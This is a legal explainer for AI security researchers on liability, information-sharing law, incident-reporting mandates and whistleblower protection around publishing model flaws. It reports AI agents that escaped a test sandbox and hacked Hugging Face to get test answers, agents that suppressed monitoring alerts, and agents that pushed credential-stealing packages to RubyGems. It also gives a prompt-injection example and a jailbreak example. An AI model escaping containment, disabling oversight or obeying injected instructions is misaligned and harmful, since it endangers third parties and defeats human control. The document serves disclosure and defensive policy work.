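Negligence doesn't require intent to cause harm. A victim of fraud could argue that Saltmarsh should have foreseen that criminals would use its paper and taken more care. The victim would have to prove that Saltmarsh owed them a duty, that it was careless, and that the carelessness caused the loss.

Courts have usually rejected such claims against publishers. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on a mushroom encyclopedia ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. That ruling didn't cover the book's authors, and Saltmarsh would be both author and publisher. But a fraud victim also has the difficulty that a criminal chose to commit the fraud, possibly using a method available elsewhere.

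The publisher lost in *Braun v. Soldier of Fortune* (1992). The magazine had printed an advertisement from a "gun for hire", and a customer hired the advertiser to commit a murder. A federal appeals court upheld damages for the victim's sons because the advertisement made the danger obvious. Courts give commercial advertising less protection than research, but the case is another reason not to promote a paper by promising readers free rides.

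No US court appears to have held a security researcher liable in negligence for publishing a flaw that readers then misused. The MBTA claimed that MIT negligently supervised its students by not teaching them to disclose flaws responsibly, but the case ended before a court ruled on that claim. Saltmarsh can prepare for a similar claim by keeping a short note of why it published when it did, what it left out, and what the developers said about the risk.

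### Legal threats over published AI flaws since 2024

There seems to be no reported US case from 2024 to 2026 in which an AI developer sued an independent researcher for publishing a flaw in its model. The OpenEvidence and Microsoft suits described earlier were not about research papers.

The closest examples are less formal. One is Midjourney's repeated bans on Reid Southen. Another involves Pen Test Partners, a British security firm that described flaws in the train operator Eurostar's customer-service chatbot in December 2025. The firm said it had reported the flaws months earlier and received no useful reply. When it followed up, a Eurostar manager suggested that some people might consider this blackmail. The firm had not asked for money, and it published after Eurostar had fixed at least some of the flaws.

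Legal threats are probably more common than public cases suggest, because a researcher who gives in to a lawyer's letter has little reason to publicize it. Still, many people have published jailbreaks under their own names since 2023, and a developer that sued one of them would draw far more attention to the flaw. If Saltmarsh receives a threat, it should get legal advice before replying or taking the paper down.

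## Share findings as an organisation

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) gives strong legal protection to a company that warns other companies, including competitors, about a conventional security flaw in an AI system. The protection is doubtful for most jailbreaks and almost certainly absent for biased output. The law expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again.

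### Why a company's lawyers may object

If one of the four developers reproduces Saltmarsh's jailbreak and its safety team wants to warn the other three, the company's lawyers may tell the team not to.

They will probably worry most about creating proof of what the company knew. People who sue over a dangerous product can often win more money if they show that the company knew of the danger and did nothing. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a Ford Pinto that caught fire after another car hit it from behind. Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel system was vulnerable. If the developer emails its competitors in March that its chatbot gives out poison recipes, and a victim's family sues in June, the family's lawyers would use that email to show that the developer knew of the danger.

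Keeping quiet doesn't remove this risk, because the other side in a lawsuit can usually demand relevant internal documents, even if the company never shared them. Fixing the flaw helps more, because under the federal rules of evidence a plaintiff generally can't use a later repair to prove that a product was defective. However, courts often still admit the investigation that led to the repair. A company that shares a finding should therefore also keep a dated record of how it responded.

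The lawyers may also worry about *privilege*, which lets a company keep confidential legal advice out of court. A related rule protects documents that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. A company usually loses the privilege if it sends the legal advice to another company. An exception covers parties with a common legal interest, but a court may decide that two companies fixing the same flaw share only a technical interest.

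Routing a report through lawyers doesn't necessarily make it privileged either. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give customers who were suing it a consultant's report on a data breach. The bank's lawyers had arranged the report, but the court found that the bank would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit. Capital One had also shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant. It is safer to write a technical description that the company is willing to see in court and a separate legal analysis that stays with its lawyers.

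Findings from a live product often contain customers' conversations. Sharing them could break the company's privacy promises or its contracts with business customers. Engineers can avoid much of this risk by reproducing the flaw with invented data and sharing those results instead.

Competitors who share information can be accused of coordinating in breach of antitrust law. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because technical details about attacks are very different from prices. The risk arises if competitors on a call about a jailbreak end up agreeing when to release new models or which customers to refuse.

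Most of these concerns predate AI chatbots. Cadwalader's *President Obama Signs Cybersecurity Act of 2015 to Encourage Cybersecurity Information Sharing* lists antitrust, privacy, public-records requests and the use of shared information in enforcement among the obstacles to sharing that Congress was trying to remove.

### How CISA 2015 works

CISA 2015 is separate from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is also called CISA. Sharing under the law is voluntary. A company that wants its protection can work through these steps:

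1. **Check that the finding is a "cyber threat indicator".** The definition, published by GovInfo, covers information "necessary to describe or identify" various features of an attack. They include a security vulnerability, a method of exploiting one or of defeating a security control, and the harm an incident caused. The law also protects the sharing of defensive measures, such as a filter that blocks a particular attack.
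2. **Check the purpose.** The company must be sharing to protect a computer system, or the information on it, from a cybersecurity threat or vulnerability. Embarrassing a competitor doesn't count.
3. **Choose the recipient.** Companies, non-profits and state or local governments can share with each other or with the federal government. A small group such as Saltmarsh qualifies as well as a large developer.
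4. **Remove personal information.** Before sharing, the company must take out anything it knows to be personal information about a specific individual, unless it relates directly to the threat. It can do this by hand or with software. An attacker's email address can stay in if it helps others to recognise the attack, but the victim's name normally has to go.
5. **Use the right channel.** When a company shares with the federal government, it normally gets protection from lawsuits only if it goes through the Department of Homeland Security's process. There are a few exceptions, including one for a regulated company talking to its regulator about a threat.

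The protections depend on who receives the information.

| Legal risk | Sharing with another company | Sharing with the federal government |
|---|---|---|
| A lawsuit over the sharing | Protected | Protected if the company uses the right channel |
| An antitrust claim | Protected, but not for price-fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts | Rarely an issue |
| Loss of privilege or trade secret protection | No specific protection | Sharing doesn't waive either |
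| A public-records request | Rarely an issue, since these laws mostly apply to governments | Exempt from federal and state disclosure laws |
| Use by a regulator | No specific protection | Agencies can't use it to regulate lawful activities, but it can inform cybersecurity rules |

The privilege row matters when a developer sends the same indicator to the government and to a competitor. Sharing it with the government doesn't waive privilege, but sharing it with the competitor may. The protection against regulators also has gaps. It covers "lawful activities", so an agency that thinks the company broke the law could argue that it doesn't apply. An agency may also be able to demand the same facts directly.

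Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* stresses that the law overrides conflicting state laws and applies "notwithstanding" other legal rules. This makes the law's protection much stronger than a company's promise not to sue. But the protection covers the act of sharing, so a customer whose data leaked can still sue over the leak. The law also leaves contracts and trade secret rights in place, so Saltmarsh couldn't use it to escape a non-disclosure agreement or to send one developer's hidden instructions to another.

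The government may use information it receives under CISA 2015 to prosecute some crimes, including CFAA offences and trade secret theft. If a developer reports Saltmarsh's testing as an attack and includes the account details, prosecutors could use them. The Justice Department's policy on good-faith research would then matter more to Saltmarsh than anything in CISA 2015.

### Three findings under the definitions

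*The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that the law doesn't specifically address artificial intelligence. No court seems to have ruled on how the law's definitions apply to AI flaws, so companies have to rely on their wording.

| Finding | Is it a cyber threat indicator? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt injection that steals data | Very probably | Share the planted text and remove the stolen data |
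| A jailbreak that produces dangerous advice | Doubtful | Share under a confidentiality agreement and don't count on the law |
| Discriminatory output | Almost certainly not, unless an attacker caused it | Take legal advice and assume that no protection applies |

If an email assistant reads a message from a stranger, follows an instruction hidden in it and forwards the user's bank statements, the stranger has used the hidden text to obtain confidential information without permission. The definition also covers ways of tricking a legitimate user into helping an attacker. It doesn't require the weakness to be fixable, so prompt injection can qualify even though developers may never fully stop it.

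A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to make poison gas is harder to fit under the law. A company could argue that the safety filter is a security control and that the jailbreak defeats it. But the law defines security controls as measures that protect a computer system and its information, whereas this filter protects people who might be poisoned. The chatbot keeps running normally and nobody's data leaks. The law's definition of a cybersecurity threat also excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer product's terms of service, which describes many jailbreaks.

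The argument is stronger if the same jailbreak can reveal hidden instructions or make an agent break into someone's network, because it then threatens a system or its information. If the company has seen either effect, it should describe it. It shouldn't present a safety problem as a security problem, because a judge would look at what the flaw does.

Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Daniel says there is a good argument that the law's current definitions could cover "a lot of what we need for AI". But Daniel wants Congress to add terms for things like *distillation attacks*, the form of model extraction that trains a copy on a model's answers. These attacks raise the same difficulty as a jailbreak, because the attacker may only be using an ordinary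 account in a forbidden way.

Discriminatory output is the clearest example of a problem the law doesn't cover. If a hiring model ranks Black applicants lower because of patterns in its training data, nobody has attacked the model or defeated a control. The law could apply if someone had deliberately corrupted the training data, since that would be an attack on the system's integrity. Otherwise, a company that warns other users of the model should assume that both it and the recipients will have a document proving what they knew and when.

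Combining these findings in one report is risky because the law protects only the part that counts as an indicator. It is better to send the stolen-data finding through a protected channel and deal with the bias separately.

### Lapses and short renewals

Since its original ten-year term ended, the law has depended on temporary extensions in government funding bills.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
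| 30 September 2025 | The original term ended and the law lapsed |
| 12 November 2025 | A funding bill revived it until 30 January 2026 |
| 3 February 2026 | After a second lapse, Congress renewed it until 30 September 2026 and backdated the renewal to 30 September 2025 |
| September 2026 | Its expiry date was now 11 December 2026, under another stopgap |
| 8 December 2026 | The House introduced a bill to fund the government until 19 March 2027, with a further extension of the law |

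The December bill had not passed when Matishak (2026) reported on it in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*. Anyone relying on the law should first check that it is in force on the day they share.

Information that a company shared while the law was in force stays protected after the law expires. The law protects information shared during a gap only if Congress backdates the next renewal. Congress did so in February 2026, but it doesn't have to do so again.

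Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law, has been the main obstacle to a long renewal. He wants it to include a ban on the government pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. His complaint is largely about past work on disinformation by the agency called CISA, not about companies sharing threat data. According to Roll Call, Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, sponsored two bills to extend the law through fiscal 2035, but Paul did not let a long extension go forward. The Trump administration has also asked for a straightforward renewal.

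In November, 35 business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year extension of the information sharing law in the annual defence bill. The House version had one and the Senate version did not, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). A long renewal may be easier in 2027, when Democrats take control of the Senate. Matishak reports that Maggie Hassan, who co-sponsored one of Peters's bills, is expected to lead the committee.

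It is hard to say how much damage the uncertainty has done. The Congressional Research Service warned that expiry could make companies less willing to share, and that the market for some cybersecurity services might even collapse. Daniel told Roll Call that there had not been "too much change" in sharing, but thought the uncertainty might have put off organisations new to it. That seems plausible, because established groups already have contracts, contacts and lawyers who know the subject, while the uncertainty gives an AI start-up that has never shared anything a reason to wait.

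### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The largest US developers also share findings under a private agreement. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-funded non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All its members had signed the agreement by March 2025, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It covers:

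- vulnerabilities and other exploitable flaws, with jailbreaks as a named example;
- threats, such as information about possible attackers and their methods;
- "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

The agreement therefore covers jailbreaks much more clearly than CISA 2015 does. It is of little use for sharing findings about discriminatory output, because the Forum limits it to serious risks to national security and public safety. A developer that finds that a hiring model is biased has no obvious way to share that finding under either the agreement or CISA 2015.

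Members may use the information they receive only to make AI safer or more secure. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, the permitted uses include improving safeguards, designing red-teaming exercises and creating training data to fix known safety gaps. These limits should reduce antitrust risk, because a member can't legitimately use a competitor's finding to plan its prices or products. But a private contract can't stop a court from ordering a member to produce documents, and it doesn't bind regulators or injured customers.

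Before the agreement took effect, the Forum arranged for researchers at other companies to hear about jailbreaks that Anthropic published and about OpenAI's reports on malicious users. By February 2026 members had used the agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on prompts that could help with either legitimate or harmful work in biology and cybersecurity. In May the Forum said that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements".

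This is good evidence that competitors can share jailbreaks without their lawyers stopping them, but it doesn't show how often they do. The Forum's updates don't include the number of reports or identify any flaw that one member fixed because of another member's warning. That secrecy may explain why Longpre and colleagues found little evidence of such sharing.

Members may also be sharing information about the people who attack their models. *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, a blog post that relays Bloomberg's reporting, describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google using the Forum to exchange intelligence on distillation attacks and breaches of their terms of service. Companies have good reason to do this when someone is copying their models on an industrial scale. But an academic who tests model extraction could look similar, and might draw the attention of several developers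 at once. This is another reason to get written permission before such a test.

Even these companies want clearer law. In June 2026 the Forum's director asked for guidance on what developers may share with each other under antitrust and export control law, and on when information they voluntarily give the government could become public (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). If companies with expert lawyers are unsure of the law, smaller ones have reason to be careful.

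Saltmarsh can't share through the Forum directly, because the agreement is still limited to members. The Forum plans to try sharing with outsiders, but it intends to start with other leading AI companies. Saltmarsh could ask a member to pass on the jailbreak, but it should still notify the other developers itself.

### Government sharing centres

Many industries have an *information sharing and analysis centre* (ISAC), in which members warn each other about threats. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed one for AI, usually called the AI-ISAC. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at the agency CISA, described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

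IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for sharing AI threat information through existing centres, and Meserole also told Congress that building on trusted relationships would be faster than creating new institutions. IT-ISAC has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it is probably right about ordinary security flaws, because the companies that need to know about them are often already members. Existing centres have less to offer someone who finds that an AI system gives dangerous advice or is biased, because they were set up to deal with attacks on computer systems.

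The White House has moved faster on a related project, a group announced in July 2026 that brings AI developers together with essential services such as banks, hospitals and energy companies (Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026)). The group is meant to share vulnerabilities that AI systems *find*, mostly in other software, rather than flaws in the AI systems themselves, so it may not want Saltmarsh's jailbreak.

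The administration is still working out how to get companies to participate. On 12 November, a US AI task force discussed how to encourage critical industries to report AI-powered attacks, according to a Reuters report relayed by EconoTimes (*AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026). CISA, an agency that has long worked with those industries on cybersecurity, is not part of the White House effort. Experts told Geller (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026) that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

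An organisation should also check who runs any centre it sends findings to. A separate body that also calls itself the AI-ISAC launched at Kennedy Space Center in October 2025, according to EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025). Its host is an association of information-sharing organisations, not the federal government. A finding sent to it would therefore be shared with a private body and would lack the privilege and public-records protections that apply to findings shared with the government. Before joining any centre, an organisation should ask who can see its reports, whether members can pass them on, and what happens to them if CISA 2015 lapses.

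## Know which reports regulators require and what may follow

Sharing under CISA 2015 is voluntary, but newer laws in the EU and several US states require AI developers to report their most serious incidents, usually within days. None of these laws requires an independent researcher to report anything, but a researcher's email to a developer can start the time the developer has to report.

Developers worry that being open with regulators will lead to lawsuits. OpenAI's experience since July 2026 partly supports this concern. California sued the company over its conduct and safety promises and used OpenAI's own reports as evidence, though it did not allege that reporting an incident was wrong.

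### Who must report what

As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Three US states have since added their own.

| Law | Who must report | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, since August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones | Serious incidents and possible fixes | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
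| EU Cyber Resilience Act, since 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | Vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting, and severe security incidents | A national cyber response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | A warning within 24 hours, details within 72 hours, a final report later |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | The Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
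| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General | 72 hours |
| Connecticut's Public Act 26-15, since October 2026 | Nobody, under its section on frontier models | Employees' concerns about catastrophic risk | An anonymous channel inside each large developer | Channel due by 1 January 2027 |

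In California, New York and Illinois, a developer that finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only build on someone else's model are exempt. The firm also warns that the Trump administration has told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, so a company should check that a law is still in force before relying on its details.

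The three states define a *critical safety incident* identically. It means any of these events:

- someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's parameters, and a person dies or is injured as a result;
- a catastrophic risk comes true, with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage;
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

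None of Saltmarsh's findings comes close to this. No state would require a report about a jailbreak that works on four companies' models, though their safety teams would care a great deal about it.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* allows fines of up to $1 million for a first failure to report and $3 million for later ones, but only against developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and many of its other duties start in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

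The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader in some ways. It includes serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. A hiring model that discriminates by race might therefore qualify in the EU, but it would fall outside the state laws and almost certainly outside CISA 2015.

But the EU's definition fits cyberattacks badly. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that lawmakers wrote it for AI systems with a particular purpose and didn't adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. "Property" in the definition appears to mean physical objects, so an attack that only compromises servers might not count. The European Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show compliance,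 both include serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither document binds courts.

Under the Code, a company has 2 days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to compel companies to cooperate. Before then, it could only ask them to.

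The Cyber Resilience Act applies to products, so it is more likely to cover an AI app on a phone than a chatbot that people use only through a website. A company that sells both needs to check whether the Act covers each one.

### When an outsider's report starts the deadline

In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour reporting period can start when a developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident has occurred. Those facts can come from anyone. Suppose a hospital emails a developer on Monday morning saying that its AI agent ignored commands to stop, changed medication orders and injured two patients. If the email includes convincing logs, the developer may have only until Thursday morning to report, even if its engineers haven't finished investigating.

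California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so the developer can more easily argue that it had to confirm the facts first. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. An outsider who works out which model was behind a known attack could therefore start the EU period by telling the company.

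Before a developer must report a vulnerability, the Cyber Resilience Act requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it. Saltmarsh's testing doesn't count, because its staff weren't malicious. If they also found a forum where criminals were using the flaw against an AI app's customers, and sent the developer proof, the developer's 24 hours to report could begin.

A researcher who thinks a deadline may apply should put the relevant facts at the top of the report, state plainly whether there is any sign of real attacks or injuries, and ask the developer to confirm receipt. The researcher doesn't need to explain to the developer what the law requires, and could easily get that wrong without a lawyer.

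Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents directly to the state. The insurance publisher IRMI describes New York's version of this, and California and Illinois have similar provisions. The protection for outsiders is thin:

- The Illinois agencies have to review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's.
- Illinois exempts incident reports from freedom-of-information requests, but officials can pass them to the federal government.
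- The Illinois Act doesn't give an outside reporter immunity from a developer's lawsuit.

A researcher also should not count on a state to warn other companies. LawAI notes that California's law lets officials share incident reports with other parts of government but not with developers exposed to the same failure. LawAI recommends letting the state send those developers confidential alerts.

California may soon require many more reports. An executive order directs state officials to recommend a new definition of critical safety incidents that covers loss of control. LawAI wants developers to report any autonomous cyberattack by a model and any escape from its developer's controls, even if no one is hurt, as well as near misses. If California adopts these proposals, outsiders who show that an agent can break out of its test environment could trigger reporting deadlines far more often than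 under current law.

### What the state laws mean for security researchers

*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (disclose.io, August 2026) reviews ten bills, four of which had become law, from seven states. It reports that none of the bills regulates security researchers or creates a new offence for them, but none contains a safe harbour for good-faith research either.

The review warns of an indirect effect, which disclose.io labels an inference rather than a requirement of the bills. A developer with a legal duty to plan for cyberattacks has one more reason to block requests that look like hacking. Someone with full permission to scan their employer's network might ask a chatbot to interpret the results and get a refusal. The developer gains little legally by checking whether the person has permission, and could look careless if it helped an attacker.

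disclose.io argues that these laws can hinder ordinary security work even though they concern disasters. It accepts that a routine security test won't kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. But it says companies comply before any disaster happens by restricting the capability that could lead to one, and the same capability helps with ordinary security work.

This seems plausible, but the review doesn't show that any company has tightened its filters because of these laws. AI companies were already refusing many hacking requests before legislators drafted these laws. Tighter filters would also mainly affect people who use AI to test other systems. Saltmarsh tests the AI models themselves, so an extra refusal may be an obstacle for its staff or simply another safeguard to test.

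A Michigan bill would create more of this pressure than the laws in California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut. It covers cyberattacks "conducted by or assisted by" an AI model, which could include almost any use of a chatbot during an attack. The four state laws cover attacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. That clearly excludes attacks in which a person directs each step, but an automated scanner running overnight may still qualify, even if the network's owner has agreed to the test.

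Connecticut is the only state in the review to deal with permission directly. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), a cyberattack requires both of these:

- access to a computer, network or information without authorisation, or beyond the authorisation given;
- damage to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information.

A test with the owner's permission therefore isn't a cyberattack. disclose.io recommends this definition to other states but points out that it isn't a safe harbour, because a developer can still treat an authorised test as misuse and block it.

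The definition may also exclude an intruder who copies confidential files without changing anything, since the files remain intact and available. It applies only to the section of the Act that protects employees and requires internal reporting channels. That section doesn't require developers to publish a plan for cyberattack risk, so Connecticut's wording will probably affect chatbot filters only if other states copy it.

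### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its models were responsible.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes an incident that occurred while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The test used agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and put the agents in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment without internet access. The agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, then hacked Hugging Face to get the test answers. No human appears to have told them to do this. According to LawAI, about 1,200 agents were involved and 700 took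 part in the attack.

OpenAI may not have had to report any of this to a US state. Nobody was hurt, which ruled out three of the four kinds of critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena think the incident might meet parts of the definition involving deception, but they doubt that it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

OpenAI did notify the European AI Office. LawAI thinks the better reading of EU law is that OpenAI had to, although the main model was for internal use only and it's uncertain how the law applies to such models. The company didn't report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a library of shared software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

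### The legal consequences so far

By late September, OpenAI faced a private lawsuit over its agents' attacks. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, also reported Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI is legally unsettled. LawAI sees a reasonable argument that the CFAA covers such incidents, but courts would have to decide whether a company can intend a break-in that its agents carried out on their own. LawAI wants Congress to have the law cover developers who recklessly cause such break-ins.

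California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the state's two main allegations are that OpenAI endangered the public by developing advanced models without necessary safeguards, which the state calls a public nuisance, and that it misled people about safety. Bonta wants a court to order changes and make the company give up profits from the alleged practices. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state began investigating after the Hugging Face hack, which it calls "entirely foreseeable".

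OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since July.

According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Opening an investigation doesn't establish that a company broke the law, and some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers this kind of testing.

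### Whether candour brought enforcement

A company can be liable for what it did, for what it said, or for failing to make a required report. Disclosure affects each kind of liability differently.

| Possible liability | What creates it | What a truthful disclosure changes |
|---|---|---|
| Public nuisance | Endangering the public through unsafe testing or development | It provides evidence, but the danger existed already |
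| A hacking claim | The agents' break-in, if the law makes the company responsible | It tells the victim whom to sue |
| Deception | False or misleading safety claims | It may show that earlier claims were false |
| Failure to report | Silence or delay when a law requires a report | It avoids the penalty if the company reports on time |
| A privacy or secrecy claim | Revealing other people's data or secrets | It creates the liability |

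California's case against OpenAI rests on the first and third rows. If OpenAI had said nothing in July, its agents would still have broken into Hugging Face, which had already made the attack public. Silence might have hidden OpenAI's part for longer, but it would also have left the company's safety promises uncorrected, which could have made a deception claim worse.

Bonta did use OpenAI's disclosures against it. He cited the company's report in early October that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and research it published a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer at another AI company could reasonably conclude that publishing safety research is risky. But advising the company to say less would also be risky, because Bonta also accused OpenAI of hiding the full extent of the problem through a "lack of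 transparency".

Arnold and Llerena expect companies that volunteer information to face more scrutiny than those that don't. The European plans offer some support for this, since they concern two companies that disclosed their own incidents. By contrast, the Wall Street Journal reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies during a test in May, and Bloomberg's report doesn't name Google as a target. Uren (2026), in *Bring On the AI Lawsuits*, also lists Meta among the companies that have disclosed similar incidents. But OpenAI's attack was especially dramatic, and regulators may have started with the most serious cases. There are too few incidents to tell which explanation is right.

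Regulators could make the choice easier. The Commission's template already states that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but the AI Office can still investigate the facts in the report. LawAI suggests going further, with a safe harbour like aviation's, where people who report can receive protection from penalties. This would be useful for near misses but is harder to justify for an attack that harmed another company, because the victim would still want compensation.

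US politicians are mostly moving in the other direction. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that AI labs shouldn't receive exemptions from liability, Uren reports. Several senators from both parties want makers and *users* of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when people misuse the models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. If Congress writes such a law without an exception for good-faith testing, the law could cover researchers who run AI agents.

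For now, a company that has to report an incident should state what it knows, give the date, and correct mistakes promptly. It should avoid reassurances it can't support. "We have found no evidence of other break-ins so far" is much easier to defend than "our systems are safe". Illinois prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

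### Protection for employees who speak up

An employee of an AI developer may know about a danger that no outsider could find. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers who tell regulators or their employer about violations of the law or about a catastrophic risk that endangers public health or safety (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

The Illinois Act gives this protection only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must also have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the Act. An engineer who thinks a chatbot gives teenagers bad diet advice probably wouldn't qualify.

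Protection under the Illinois Act also depends on who receives the report. The Act covers reports to the state emergency management agency, the Attorney General, a federal authority, or certain managers and colleagues, but it doesn't list journalists or outside researchers. If an employee of one of the four developers offers Saltmarsh internal documents, Saltmarsh should suggest that the employee speak to a lawyer first.

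Large developers in Illinois must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, and must update them monthly on the investigation. Senior management, except any executives accused of wrongdoing, sees the reports every quarter. Connecticut has a similar system but requires only "reasonable" updates.

The penalties for retaliation are weaker than those for failing to report an incident. Connecticut's fine is at most $1,000 per violation, which is very little for a large AI company, although the Attorney General can also ask for a court order. In Illinois, the million-dollar fines don't apply to retaliation, and the Act creates no new right to sue. An employee fired in retaliation would probably have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act. California's law is stronger because it lets employees sue and recover their lawyers' fees if they win.

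Employees these laws don't cover may still be protected. New York's general labour law protects employees and contractors who report substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. A federal rule also bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to keep people from telling the Securities and Exchange Commission about possible securities violations, such as misleading investors about a model's safety.

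The EU's whistleblower directive has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects people who learned about a violation through their work, including contractors and job applicants. It sometimes allows them to go public, for example when they reported to an authority and it took no appropriate action. Saltmarsh's staff found the flaws as ordinary customers of the four developers, so the directive wouldn't protect them.

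## Check the law of every country the report touches

A report that crosses a border can fall under several countries' laws, and a defence in one country doesn't prevent a prosecution in another. Belgium and Portugal protect researchers who meet strict conditions. The UK and Germany have proposed similar protection, but the UK has not enacted it and Germany appears not to have. China restricts publishing a flaw before it is fixed and forbids researchers from sharing unpublished flaws with most foreigners.

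### Why several laws apply at once

A country's computer-crime laws often apply if either the person or the computer is there. The UK's Computer Misuse Act can apply to a prompt that a researcher typed in England, even if the server was in Virginia. The CFAA can apply to the same prompt because the server is in the United States.

A US prosecutor could then ask for extradition. In *Love v United States* (2018), the English High Court refused to extradite Lauri Love, whom the US accused of hacking government computers. One reason was that British prosecutors could bring the case themselves, so a researcher who avoids extradition may still be tried at home.

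| Connection to the country | What its law may control |
|---|---|
| The researcher works there | Testing, keeping evidence and sending technical information abroad |
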